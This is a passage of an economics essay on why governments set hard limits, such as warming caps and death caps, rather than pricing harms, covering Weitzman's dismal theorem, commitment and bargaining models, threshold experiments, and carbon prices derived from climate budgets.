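Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that expected utility theory can run into the same trouble. His *dismal theorem* implies that, under certain conditions, people should give up an infinite amount of consumption today for one extra unit delivered with certainty in about two centuries.

Economists commonly assume that an extra unit of consumption is worth 1/c^η, where c is total consumption and η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much to people who have lost 90 percent of their consumption, and 10,000 times as much to people who have lost 99 percent. The average value of an extra unit is therefore finite only if the probability of losses falls faster than the value of the extra unit rises as losses get larger.

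If future growth followed a bell curve with a known spread, the probability of extreme losses would fall fast enough to keep the expected value of an extra unit of consumption finite. But people have to estimate the spread from limited evidence, which contains few or no extreme events. Allowing for this uncertainty turns the bell curve into a distribution with a *fat tail*, in which the probability of an extreme outcome falls more slowly than exponentially. Far enough out, each further tenfold loss of consumption is almost as likely as the one before but makes the extra unit 100 times as valuable, so its expected value is infinite. More evidence makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes the expected value finite.

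Weitzman applied this to the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. He used 22 studies cited by the IPCC in 2007 to put the chance of more than 7°C at 5 percent and the chance of more than 10°C at 1 percent. After adding feedbacks such as methane from thawing permafrost, he assumed a 5 percent chance of more than 10°C and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain" and argued that the uncertainty was itself a reason to take the small chance of extreme warming seriously.

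To get a finite answer, Weitzman put a floor under consumption, below which civilization does not survive. The floor depends on how much people would pay to reduce the chance of falling below it, a sort of value of a statistical life for civilization. Ordinary estimates for one person are roughly 100 times annual consumption, and Weitzman thought the figure for civilization must be much higher. If it is 1,000 times, people should give up about 83 percent of their consumption to avoid a 0.5 percent chance of the catastrophe. If it is 100 times, the same formula gives 33 percent. So the calculation needs a price for the survival of civilization, and someone might have set a limit in the hope of not having to name one.

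### Replies to the theorem

Horowitz and Lange (2014), in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty*, show that society should devote only a finite amount of resources to protection even where Weitzman's measure applies. Even if the first sure unit of future consumption is infinitely valuable, later units are not, because the first guarantees that people will have something in the worst case. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that people will have nothing in the future, and otherwise they will have as much as we do. If they are certain to receive whatever we store for them, and η is 2, we should store about 13 percent of our consumption.

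Millner accepts this argument but doubts that anyone can transfer consumption to the future with certainty. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that disasters remain possible under a wide range of policies. He therefore asks how quickly the chance of extreme warming falls as warming T increases. If it falls in proportion to 1/T^g, and consumption at high temperatures in proportion to 1/T^γ, the expected loss is finite only if

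g > 1 + γ(η − 1)

Nordhaus's climate model has γ = 2, and a standard model of climate feedbacks gives g = 2. With these values, the condition fails for any η of 1.5 or more, including the value of 2 that Weitzman used, so the infinity also arises in the choice between policies.

Nordhaus attacked the assumptions about both value and probability. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), a draft of *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), considers an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's utility function without a floor, they should pay however small the chance of impact, even if it is one in 10 to the power of a million. People don't behave this way, and it is hard to see why they should.

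Nordhaus objects that Weitzman's probabilities come from averaging the extreme estimates of separate studies, and that combining the studies would give a narrower range. He also argues from Antarctic ice records that doubling carbon dioxide cannot cause more than about 12°C of warming. He examines falls in output in 188 countries since 1950 and finds that the tail would be fat enough for the theorem to hold only if η were 4 or more, which is higher than economists usually observe.

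The last of these arguments is the weakest. The falls in output came mostly from wars and commodity slumps that the countries survived, so they are poor evidence about the end of civilization. A ceiling on warming helps more, but only if damage at the ceiling is also limited. Millner points out that the usual damage functions leave people with some consumption even when the average temperature reaches the boiling point of blood. If consumption can reach zero at some temperature, any chance of reaching that temperature makes the expected loss infinite when η is 1 or more, even without a fat tail.

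He finds the objection to the utility function more convincing. If losing everything is extremely bad but not infinitely bad, the theorem no longer affects the choice between policies, because sufficiently improbable outcomes cannot change their ranking. This argument still needs care when many people's preferences are added up. Millner constructs a population in which each person's utility has a lower bound but society's total does not, because a very small number of people are extremely averse to risk.

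### Whether the theorem justifies a limit

What Millner's condition implies depends on how far climate policy thins the tail. If the tail is thin enough under every policy, ordinary cost-benefit analysis works. If it is thin enough only above a certain level of effort, the best policy must involve at least that much effort, so expected utility theory itself supports a hard limit. If no policy makes it thin enough, the expected loss is infinite whatever people do, and the only candidate for a best policy is to spend everything.

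A limit thus follows only in the middle case, and finding it requires knowing how the tail responds to policy. Millner says research has hardly settled this. People also lack this kind of knowledge under deep uncertainty.

In the third case, the theorem looks more like evidence that the damage model needs a bound. If a loss is infinite, we cannot compare two small chances of it, as with the doctor and the three drugs. Society also cannot spend everything on the climate and everything on pandemics, nuclear weapons and asteroids. Weitzman wanted analysts to keep doing cost-benefit analysis with the tail included, rather than recommend spending everything. He also wanted governments to pay for research into how fat the tail is and how to thin it quickly.

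His objection to simply adding a bound is still a good one, because the answer depends heavily on where the bound is set, as the figures of 33 and 83 percent show, and there is little evidence for where to set it. The theorem is therefore a stronger argument for stating the bound openly than for any particular limit on warming.

### Extinction and the case for calculating

Andrew Leigh, an economist and member of the Australian government, defended applying cost-benefit analysis even to human extinction in a lecture published by the Australian Treasury as *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026). Extinction differs from other disasters because nobody recovers from it. Leigh represents this by multiplying the welfare of each period by a survival term, which is 1 while humanity exists and 0 ever after. He accepts that expected values are harder to calculate without reliable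 probabilities, but argues that giving up cost-benefit analysis would deprive us of "a disciplined way" to reckon with the size of the loss.

His main evidence comes from the economist Charles Jones, who asked in 2025 how much society should spend to reduce the risk that AI ends humanity. In some versions of Jones's model, spending 1 percent of GDP a year is justified even if future generations count for nothing. In the main version, the figure is above 8 percent. For comparison, limiting deaths from COVID cost about 4 percent of GDP. The right amount also depends on how productive AI safety research is, which nobody knows well.

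The approach can work even when the risk is very poorly known, so an unknown probability is not in itself a reason to refuse to calculate. Suppose a programme would remove a chance of extinction that may be as low as 0.1 percent or as high as 10 percent. If each person alive values their own life at 100 years of consumption, the programme is worth between 0.1 and 10 years of consumption per person. If it costs 1 percent of a year's consumption, it is worth having at either end of the range, and even Bewley's cautious government would adopt it.

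The calculation is less useful for deciding where to stop. As a government adopts more measures, the next one usually costs more and achieves less, until its cost falls inside the range of possible benefits. Leigh would favour safety at this point, since people cannot learn from an extinction and try again. That is reasonable, but it does not determine how much more the government should spend on safety.

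A limit can be a response to not knowing the price of a harm. The economists Joseph Stiglitz and Nicholas Stern told The Intercept that climate change carries extreme risks and that "we cannot pretend" to know their probabilities. Governments that agree with them may choose a maximum temperature because they do not trust any estimate of what another tenth of a degree would do. An analyst who then treats the limit's shadow price as the governments' valuation of the harm credits them with a number they did not have.

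Such governments still have some views about cost, since they would hardly have agreed to 2°C if they had expected meeting it to take half of world income. But the range of costs they would have accepted may be very wide. Their response to new evidence about damage could help show whether ignorance was the reason for the limit. A government that chose a limit because it could not estimate the damage has good reason to reconsider when reliable estimates arrive, even if the cost of meeting the limit has not changed, whereas a government that puts avoiding the harm before every other good does not.

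## Theory: limits as commitments and bargains

A government may also keep a limit because it promised to, even after it has reliable estimates. A parliament can sometimes do better with a limit that differs from the one it would choose case by case, even if it knows what each death costs to avoid and what avoiding it is worth. It may want to restrain its successors or influence other countries, or it may have found only one limit that everyone would agree to. The shadow price then reflects these purposes as well as the harm.

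### Promises that are worth breaking

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government that always does what is best at the moment can end up worse off than one that follows a fixed rule. This holds even if the government shares society's goals and knows exactly what its policies will do, because people act now on what they expect the government to do later.

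One of their examples is a flood plain. Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that people gain $10 million by building houses there instead of on a hill. Once the houses stand, floods would do $50 million of damage and levees costing $30 million would prevent it, so the levees are worth building. People foresee this and build on the flood plain, and society spends $30 million for a gain of $10 million. If the government could have bound itself never to build levees, people would have built on the hill. Economists call this *time inconsistency*, which means that the best plan at the start is no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out.

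Now suppose the government does bind itself, a few people build on the plain anyway, and it refuses to spend $30 million to prevent $50 million of damage. It may value a dollar of its citizens' property at a full dollar and refuse because it wants to keep people out of every other flood plain. An analyst who sees the refusal might wrongly conclude that it values a dollar of their property at 60 cents or less.

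Their main example is inflation. In the model, unemployment u differs from its natural level u* only when inflation x differs from the inflation xᵉ that people expected:

u = u* + k(xᵉ − x)

Here k is a positive constant. A government that is free to choose the inflation rate is always tempted to create a little more inflation than people expect. People come to expect this, so the country gets high inflation and its usual unemployment rate. A rule of zero inflation would give the same unemployment rate without the inflation.

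The shadow price of this zero-inflation rule depends on when an analyst calculates it. Once people expect zero inflation, allowing one point of it would cut unemployment by k points, so the shadow price looks high. But if the government announced the extra point in advance, people would expect it and unemployment would not fall, so the shadow price would be zero. Kydland and Prescott assume that society likes zero inflation best, which means that the first small rise above zero does almost no harm. That assumption fits only the shadow price calculated before people form their expectations, which is zero.

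### The best cap for someone who foresees temptation

A rule that removes all choice works badly when circumstances change. Halac and Yared note of fiscal rules that a constitution cannot specify what to do in every contingency, so some discretion may be worth keeping. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2005) worked out how much. They first model a person who will be tempted to spend too much but will also learn how urgently the money is needed, then apply the same mathematics to citizens who restrain a government biased towards spending.

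It also fits a coal ministry. Suppose that only the ministry can observe how badly the country needs coal each year. The need, θ, is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, and it multiplies the value of coal, so when L thousand people die, the marginal coal is worth θ(40 − 4L) million dollars a death. Parliament values each death avoided at $20 million. The ministry is close to the industry and counts only a fraction β of that. With β = 0.75, it counts $15 million. Parliament can forbid some numbers of deaths, but it cannot charge or reward the ministry. The best rule then follows in four steps:

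1. Left alone, the ministry lets deaths rise until the marginal coal is worth $15 million a death. In a normal year, with θ = 1, that means 6,250 deaths, while parliament would choose 5,000.
2. At any need θ, the ministry chooses what parliament would choose at a need of θ/β. At 0.9, for example, it acts as parliament would at 1.2.
3. If θ is above 1.125, then θ/β is above 1.5, and no possible need would justify the ministry's choice. Parliament loses nothing by removing all freedom in that range.
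4. It pays to remove somewhat more. The cap should bind from the need θp at which θp/β equals the average of all needs from θp upwards. Here θp is 0.9, since 0.9/0.75 = 1.2, which is the average of the needs between 0.9 and 1.5.

Parliament therefore caps deaths at about 5,830, the number the ministry would choose at a need of 0.9, and leaves it free below that.

No rule does better than this simple cap if (1 − β)θf(θ) + F(θ) never falls as θ rises to θp, where F(θ) is the chance that the need is below θ and f(θ) is the density of the need. Roughly, greater needs must not become rarer too quickly. With β = 0.75, the density may fall no faster than 1/θ⁵, so a uniform distribution meets the condition. Where the condition fails, parliament can improve on the cap by also forbidding some range of death tolls below it.

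| Need for coal | Deaths parliament would choose | Deaths the ministry would choose | Deaths under the cap | Shadow price of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3,750 | about 5,310 | about 5,310 | zero |
| 1.0 | 5,000 | 6,250 | about 5,830 | about $17 million |
| 1.2 | about 5,830 | 6,875 | about 5,830 | $20 million |
| 1.5 | about 6,670 | 7,500 | about 5,830 | $25 million |

The shadow price reflects both the value parliament places on a life and the value of restraining the ministry. In a year of great need, parliament gives up $25 million of coal to avoid a death that it values at $20 million. It accepts the extra $5 million loss in order to restrain the ministry in other years, when the coal is worth less than the lives. Over all the years in which the cap binds, the shadow price averages exactly $20 million. An analyst with a long run of data could therefore recover the valuation,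 but only by assuming that parliament designed the cap this carefully.

Setting a cap at all is a sign that parliament distrusts the ministry. If the ministry counted each death as a $20 million loss, as parliament does, parliament would set no cap. If the ministry counted only $10 million, the best cap would be 5,000 deaths, and that cap would bind every year. A stricter limit can thus reflect more distrust of the people in charge rather than more concern for life.

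Amador and colleagues point out that governments have used monetary incentives as well as caps to limit pollution. If parliament could charge the ministry $5 million per death, and the ministry cared about its budget, the bias would disappear and no cap would be necessary.

### Numbers that people can agree on

Even without temptation, people may need a limit that others will recognise. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, asked 40 people to claim a share of $100 without talking to their partner. If the two claims exceeded $100, neither would get anything. Thirty-six of them claimed exactly $50. In another question, the owner and the finder of $16 had to agree on a reward, and a mediator proposed a two-to-one split, rounded to $11 and $5. All 15 respondents followed the rounded proposal.

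Schelling called such an option a *focal point*. It stands out, so each person expects the others to choose it and expects them to expect the same. Precedent, symmetry or a round number can make an option stand out, but none of them makes it fair or efficient. Focal points matter in open negotiation too. *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'* quotes Schelling as writing that the outcome must be "a point from which neither expects the other to retreat".

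For a temperature limit, 2°C is such a point but 1.93°C is not, because a delegate who accepted 1.93°C would presumably accept 1.94°C too. This undermines the premise that the people who set a limit could have moved it slightly. If the only real alternatives were 1.5°C and 2.5°C, choosing 2°C implies only a range of valuations, as with the whole power stations.

A limit can also be worth more than the harm it prevents directly, because others may copy it. Suppose five countries each suffer $10 of damage from every tonne of a pollutant, and each will cut a tonne only if the others do. If a country agrees to cut one tonne, total emissions fall by five tonnes, which saves that country $50. It would therefore accept a limit with a shadow price of nearly $50 a tonne, five times the damage it suffers from each tonne. Similarly, when AI developers set their ceilings on risk by what their rivals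 allow, the shadow prices of those ceilings can differ from the developers' own valuations of the harm.

### Thresholds as enforcers

Countries usually struggle to cooperate on pollution because each pays for its own cuts and gets only part of the benefit. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, showed that a catastrophic threshold can make cooperation easier if everyone knows where it is. When all the other countries do their share, the last country decides whether the catastrophe happens, so it does its share too, as long as the loss is large enough. Doing nothing is also stable, since no country can prevent the catastrophe alone. But a treaty then only has to coordinate countries on the better of two stable outcomes, which treaties do well. If the threshold is uncertain, cooperation usually becomes hard again, because one country's cuts change the probability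 of catastrophe only slightly.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at 10 cents each and another ten at €1 each, and every chip earned each member of the group 5 cents. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

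If everyone buys 15 chips, each student ends up with €32.50, against €16 if nobody buys any. Once the others have bought their 15, nobody gains by saving €1 on the last chip. If the threshold could instead lie anywhere between 100 and 200, each additional chip in that range cuts the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the buyer. Adding the 5 cents that every chip earns, the buyer gets 20 cents from an expensive chip that costs €1, while the whole group gets €2.

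The results mostly fit the theory. With a known threshold, eight of ten groups avoided the catastrophe, and each of the two failures happened because one student gave far less than promised. When the threshold was known but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded. When only the threshold was uncertain, just one of the ten groups reduced the chance of catastrophe, to 93 percent. The theory predicted that students would buy nothing in this case, but groups bought 77 chips on average.

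Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for the point where cooperation breaks down. If the threshold may lie anywhere in a range of R chips, an expensive chip is worth 15/R + 0.05 euros to its buyer. This exceeds its €1 price only when R is below about 15.8.

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
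|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | none | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | none | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | none | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row still had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping, so the break comes roughly where the theory predicts.

In later experiments, groups cooperated less reliably when the threshold was uncertain or expensive. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people play ten rounds in groups of six. Nine of ten groups raised $120 when they knew that this was the threshold, but only three of ten did when it could be anything up to $240. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, they had 750 people play in groups of five. Every group reached a known threshold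 that took half of its money, but only 64 percent reached one that took three quarters. When the more expensive threshold was also uncertain, 28 percent of groups raised its expected amount.

*One bad apple spoils the barrel* reports that an uncertain threshold made no difference to giving when contributions were simply added up, but did harm when the smallest contribution decided the outcome. In *On the provision of public goods with probabilistic and ambiguous thresholds*, uncertainty generally reduced success, most of all when players did not know the probabilities. So the collapse is probably not a general law. All of these results also come from games played for small stakes by people in equal positions, and countries are not in equal positions.

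The 2012 experiment also casts doubt on inferring valuations from declared limits. When the threshold was uncertain, students proposed an average target of 166 chips, compared with 152 when it was known, but then bought half as many. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said they had made their proposals to get the others to contribute. Meeting a target of 166 would have meant paying €1 for the last chip, but two thirds of the students bought either no chips or exactly the ten cheap ones. A price inferred from the target would therefore have reflected how much the students hoped others would contribute.

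### A limit that suits only the median party

A limit that several parties set together need not match what any one of them wants. Suppose three countries negotiate a common limit on a pollutant and split the cost equally. The first wants to tighten the limit as long as avoiding another tonne costs less than $5, the second less than $20, and the third less than $80.

Under majority rule, the three countries settle on a limit with a shadow price of $20. At $10, the second and third countries would vote to tighten the limit, and at $30, the first and second would vote to loosen it. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that the median voter's favourite level wins whenever each voter has a favourite and likes other levels less the further they are from it. The shadow price therefore reflects only the median country's valuation. If the third country's valuation rose from $80 to $800, the limit would not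 change.

With other procedures, the same three countries would produce other prices:

| Procedure | Shadow price of the agreed limit |
|---|---|
| All must consent to any tightening, starting from no limit | $5 |
| Majority vote | $20 |
| All must consent, but countries can pay one another | $35 |
| All must consent to any loosening, starting from a very strict limit | $80 |

The $35 is the average of the three valuations. At a shadow price of $20, cutting another tonne would cost each country a third of that price. After paying its share, the third country would gain $20, the first would lose $5, and the second would break even, so the third could compensate the first and still gain. Such deals remain possible until the price reaches $35.

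Real bargains also cover several subjects. The first country might accept $20 in return for fishing rights, and then part of the price per tonne is a payment for those rights. Official carbon prices computed from an agreed target reflect all these features of the bargain.

### Is the commitment worth its cost?

An economist can reply that a commitment still has a cost, and that somebody judged the whole arrangement worth it. Parliament had to decide that its cap was worth having even at $25 million a death, and each of the three countries could have left the talks.

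This seems right, and it implies that commitments have something to do with valuation. But the people who set a limit judged the lives saved and the restraint together. If the limit has a shadow price of $30 million a death, they may value the life at $20 million and the restraint at $10 million, or the other way round. To separate the two, an analyst needs evidence other than the price, such as how the same people decide when nobody needs restraining.

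The value of restraint is clearest when costs rise. Suppose gas imports stop and the need for coal jumps to 3, twice the highest level parliament had planned for. The shadow price of the 5,830-death cap rises to $50 million, and parliament could gain $30 million for each further death it allowed. Pressure to relax the limit grows with that gain. If parliament keeps its word, it forgoes $30 million for each death avoided.

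Coal companies will anticipate this, as people did on the flood plain. Suppose the shadow price would be $20 million with filters and $60 million without them. If the companies believe parliament will give way at $40 million, they don't install filters, the price rises to $60 million, and parliament gives way. If they believe parliament will hold firm, they install the filters and parliament never faces the choice. The law and the valuation are the same in both cases, yet the observed price differs by a factor of three.

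This creates another problem for the cost-change test. A parliament that keeps its limit when doing so costs $50 million per death prevented may be putting lives before everything else, or it may be protecting its reputation. If it relaxes the limit, we learn that it valued the life and its reputation together at less than $50 million.

### Safety valves

One compromise is to keep the limit until meeting it becomes too expensive. Under a *safety valve*, or price ceiling, the government sells as many extra permits as people want at a fixed price. Marc Roberts and Michael Spence proposed a scheme of this kind in 1976, which also included a price floor.

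The coal country's limit of 5,000 deaths had a shadow price of $28 million when costs turned out high and $12 million when they turned out low. If parliament sells extra permits at $24 million per death and buys back unused ones at $16 million, deaths rise to 6,000 when costs are high and fall to 4,000 when they are low. Both totals are optimal for the official whose valuation of a death rises by $4 million with each additional thousand deaths. To that official, the scheme is worth an average of $4 billion a year more than either the plain limit or a plain charge of $20 million per death.

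A price ceiling is more credible because it commits the people who set it to less. Companies know that the price will not pass $24 million, so they have little reason to hope that a crisis will end the limit. The ceiling also states openly that the people who set it would rather accept another death than pay more than $24 million to prevent it, which an analyst could not have inferred from a limit alone. But with a ceiling, the limit is no longer hard. The ceiling can also be the result of a bargain, in which case $24 million may again be only the median party's valuation.

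Some rules let people exceed a limit through a procedure that requires effort instead of payment, such as an emergency vote or a long public inquiry. Economists call this kind of deliberate waste *money burning*, and Amador and colleagues concluded that in many cases the best rule contains none. Ambrus and Egorov corrected two of their results in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*. They showed that money burning can be part of the best rule even when there are only two possible levels of need, and that it can fall on the people whose need is greatest. A burdensome procedure can make sense if it deters people who only want to exceed the limit but lets through those who badly need to.

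Safety valves are dangerous where the limit marks a real threshold. In the game with 150 chips, suppose students could pay a fee instead of buying their last few chips. If a group was buying exactly 150 and one student paid the fee instead, everyone would lose €15 unless the organisers used the money to buy the missing chips. To cover those chips, the fee would have to be at least €1 per chip, the price of an expensive one, so students would save nothing by paying it.

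## Climate models and governments: carbon prices computed from limits

Modellers have computed hundreds of shadow prices for carbon, and some governments use them to decide which roads and power stations are worth building. The prices come from *integrated assessment models*, which combine a model of the economy and its energy supply with a simple model of the climate. To derive a price from a warming limit such as 2°C, modellers usually first convert the limit into a *carbon budget*, the total carbon dioxide that people may still emit. This works because warming is nearly proportional to the total emitted so far, almost regardless of when people emitted it. At an event summarised by the Channel Tunnel operator Getlink (2026), the economist Christian Gollier put the remaining budget for 2°C at 900 billion tonnes.

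The modellers then look for the cheapest way to stay within the budget. The carbon price in a given year is the cost of cutting the last tonne needed that year, so a single limit produces a price for each year.

### Why the price of a carbon budget rises at the interest rate

Cutting an extra tonne of emissions today leaves room in the budget to emit an extra tonne later. Suppose the last tonne costs €100 to cut today and will cost €300 in 20 years, and money earns 3 percent a year. Cutting one more tonne today and one fewer in 20 years costs €100, which would have grown to €181, and saves €300, so the original plan was not the cheapest. Shifting cuts between the two dates stops saving money only when the later cost is 1.81 times today's, which means that in the cheapest plan the carbon price rises at the interest rate.

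This is *Hotelling's rule*, which Harold Hotelling derived in 1931 for owners of an exhaustible resource such as a mine. Gollier (2024) points out in *The cost-efficiency carbon pricing puzzle* that a stricter target or worse technology should raise the starting price but not the growth rate.

A price based on damage behaves differently. The *social cost of carbon* is the present value of all the harm that one more tonne will do. If this price is p, the interest rate is r, and a tonne in the air does damage D this year, then

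growth rate of p = r − D/p

Postponing a cut by a year saves a year's interest on its cost but adds a year's damage. With a price of €150, an interest rate of 3 percent and damage of €2 a year, the price grows by about 1.7 percent a year. The American government's 2016 estimates, which Gollier cites, grow at a similar rate. With a discount rate of 3 percent, they rise from $42 a tonne in 2020 to $69 in 2050, or 1.65 percent a year.

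A planner with an emissions budget can also care about the damage emissions do. Suppose a country would emit 100 tonnes now and 100 tonnes a generation later, by which time money saved now will have doubled. Its emissions budget for the two periods together is 100 tonnes. In each period, the first tonne costs almost nothing to cut and the hundredth costs €100. Suppose also that emitting a tonne now rather than later does an extra €15 of damage, because the warming starts a generation earlier.

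| What the planner considers | Tonnes cut now | Tonnes cut later | Price now | Price later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The budget only | 33 | 67 | €33 | €67 |
| The budget and the early damage | 43 | 57 | €43 | €57 |

The budget is the same in both rows, but the second path starts with a higher price and ends with a lower one. Of the €43, €15 is the price of early damage and €28 comes from the budget. Taking the whole €43 as the shadow price of the limit would overstate that price by about half.

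### Gollier's puzzle

Most published price paths are much steeper than Hotelling's rule allows. Gollier found that, in 767 model runs from the database behind the IPCC's fifth assessment report, the carbon price grew by an average of 7.04 percent a year after inflation between 2020 and 2050, with a median of 5.7 percent. In a 2021 VoxEU column, *Efficient carbon pricing under uncertainty*, he reported similar official paths, with growth of 8 percent a year in the French government's recommended prices and 15 percent a year for a decade in a British series.

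The growth rate greatly affects what people should do today. A price that reaches €600 in 2050 starts in 2020 at about €80 if it grows by 7 percent a year, and at about €215 if it grows by 3.5 percent.

Gollier first considered whether risk could explain the steep paths. Cutting a tonne early is an investment that saves the uncertain cost of cutting one later. If the economy grows faster than expected, people emit more and need more expensive cuts to stay within the budget. The investment then pays best when people are rich and need the money least, so investors demand a higher return, as they do for shares. If technology disappoints instead, later cuts are expensive and people are poorer, so early cuts act as insurance and can earn less than the interest rate.

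To see which effect is stronger, Gollier built a model of the European Union with two periods of 15 years. Without a climate policy, the EU would be expected to emit about 115 billion tonnes over the 30 years, but its budget is about 49 billion. Growth, technology and the budget itself are all uncertain. The first effect was stronger in the model. With an interest rate of about 1 percent, the expected carbon price should grow by about 3.5 percent a year. Risk therefore explains part of the puzzle, but the carbon price in the average model run still rises twice as fast as it should.

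Gollier attributes the rest to restrictions in the models. Many runs follow emission paths that the modellers fixed in advance, instead of spreading the budget over time in the cheapest way. He thinks the modellers did this because a high price today is politically difficult. If he is right, the price in a given year reflects the prescribed path as well as the shadow price of the temperature limit, much as the coal country's two laws shared one marginal cost. A tonne emitted in 2020 uses up as much of the budget as one emitted in 2050, so a low price for 2020 on such a path doesn't mean that anyone thought the earlier tonne would do less harm.

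Even an efficient path only gives the expected carbon price. Under a rigid carbon budget, every surprise about growth or technology changes the price, and Gollier finds that this makes future prices very uncertain. He would compensate investors for the risk with a higher expected return rather than put a floor and a ceiling on the price.

### Counting the damage below the limit

If a path only has to meet a budget, a decade at 1.9°C counts as no worse than a decade at 1.2°C. In 2021, modellers tested how much this omission matters using REMIND, a model of the world economy with 12 regions and more than 50 energy technologies. They set a budget of 1,300 billion tonnes from 2011 onwards, for a two-thirds chance of staying below 2°C. In one set of runs they minimized only the cost of cutting emissions, and in another they added the damage from warming on the way to the limit to the cost being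 minimized.

Warming in these runs slows economic growth, and the main uncertainty is how long the loss lasts. The social cost of carbon is $9 a tonne if the economy recovers at once from each year's damage and $201 if it never recovers. The modellers therefore varied how long the damage persists, from five years to forever, and how the climate responds. Including damage as well as the carbon budget raised the median carbon price in 2030 from $61 to $115 a tonne and lowered global emissions that year from 33 to 28 billion tonnes. Later in the century, the path with damage had the lower price. For a limit of 1.5°C, the difference nearly disappeared.

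On the second kind of path, the carbon price is the social cost of carbon plus a part that comes from the limit. With the most persistent damage, the best path in REMIND warms the world by 1.7°C without a limit. A 2°C limit would then be slack and its shadow price would be zero, although carbon would still cost about $200 a tonne. With the much milder damage function of Nordhaus's model, the best path without a limit warms the world by 2.7°C, so most of the carbon price under a 2°C limit would come from the limit. A high carbon price therefore doesn't show that a limit is expensive unless one knows how much of the price comes from the damage.

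van der Wijst, Hof and van Vuuren (2021), in *On the optimality of 2°C targets and a decomposition of uncertainty*, covered a wider range of assumptions with a simpler model. They combined a basic model of economic growth with low, medium and high values for mitigation costs and damages, five scenarios for population and income, three responses of the climate to emissions, and three discount rates. With a fixed budget of 1,344 billion tonnes, counting medium damages could double the initial price. The size of the effect depended on the cost of cutting emissions. The initial price rose by 32 percent if cuts were expensive and by 282 percent if they were cheap, since damage then makes up more of the total.

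The discount rate, which the model applies to future welfare simply because it lies in the future, mattered about as much. Lowering it from 3 to 1.5 percent a year nearly doubled the initial price, and lowering it again to 0.1 percent nearly doubled the price again, even though the model counted no damage. Governments in Paris did not agree on a discount rate, so an analyst who infers their valuation from today's shadow price has to choose one, and that choice can change the answer almost fourfold. Over the whole century, the cost of cutting emissions was the largest source of variation. The climate's response accounted for less than 0.5 percent of the variance because the budget was already fixed.

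### One end point, several limits

A goal of 1.5°C of warming in 2100 can be written as several different limits. The limit can apply to temperature, to cumulative emissions, or to *radiative forcing*, the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap. It can hold at all times, or only from 2100 onwards, which allows an overshoot before then.

Coppens and Venmans (2025), in *The welfare properties of climate targets*, compared these versions in one model. They fitted its costs to 109 published scenarios and made rapid cuts expensive, because such cuts force people to scrap equipment early. They then chose a damage function under which the best path peaks at 1.60°C and reaches 1.5°C in 2100. To measure the limits against this path, they removed the damage from the model and imposed each kind of limit in turn.

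| Limit for 1.5°C | Peak warming | Net removal of carbon dioxide by 2100 | Welfare loss against the best path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative emissions | 1.61°C | none | $0.7 trillion |
| Temperature, from 2100 | 1.70°C | 344 billion tonnes | $12.7 trillion |
| Radiative forcing, from 2100 | 1.73°C | 471 billion tonnes | $22.8 trillion |
| Temperature, at all times | 1.50°C | none | $23.1 trillion |

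The two worst limits lose about $23 trillion each, for opposite reasons. A temperature limit without overshoot requires very fast cuts in the 2020s, because past emissions have used up most of the room under the limit. A forcing limit that applies from 2100 encourages delay. About half of a tonne emitted today will have left the air by 2100, so an early tonne counts for less against the limit than a late one. But the warming from the early tonne hardly fades, so there is no climate reason to count it for less. This lower weight also makes the carbon price grow at the discount rate plus the rate at which carbon dioxide leaves the air, so the price starts lower than Hotelling's rule alone would imply.

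On the best path, the price starts at $264 a tonne and at first grows by 1.2 percent a year, compared with 3.3 percent under Hotelling's rule. Most of the difference comes from the damage term, and some comes from learning, since early cuts make later ones cheaper. For 2°C, the best initial price is $152 and the choice of limit matters less, with losses between $2.5 trillion and $6.3 trillion.

These losses are calculated by assuming that each target is optimal, as people also do when they infer a valuation from a limit. Coppens and Venmans make this assumption openly to isolate the effect of timing, and do not claim to know the right target. Their finding implies that even if governments had weighed costs against damage and arrived at 1.5°C, the price from a forcing limit would not be their valuation of a tonne.

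The wording of a limit also strongly affects carbon prices in the IPCC's scenarios. *Carbon prices for Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Wangsness and Rosendahl 2022), a review for Norway's Institute of Transport Economics, covers 84 scenarios consistent with 1.5°C. Their median carbon price in 2050 was €480 a tonne. Among the 50 scenarios without a large overshoot, the median was €832. The Paris clause does not mention overshoot, so it is consistent with either figure.

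### Total costs and marginal prices

*Costs and Benefits of the Paris Climate Targets* (Tol, 2022) compares the targets' total costs with their total benefits, using the IPCC's cost estimates and 61 published estimates of climate damage. In its central estimates, meeting the 2°C target would cost about 3.8 percent of world output in 2100 and bring benefits of about 2.8 percent. For 1.5°C, the figures are about 5.6 and 3.2 percent. Both targets therefore fail the cost-benefit test, although Tol accepts that a low discount rate and strong aversion to risk can justify them.

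Other damage estimates reverse the result. Van der Wijst and colleagues found that the benefits of their 2°C budget exceeded its costs in 95 percent of the combinations of assumptions with medium or high damages, and in 40 percent of those with the low damages of Nordhaus's model. Tol himself notes that the published estimates are too low by an average of 63 percent because they leave out many effects.

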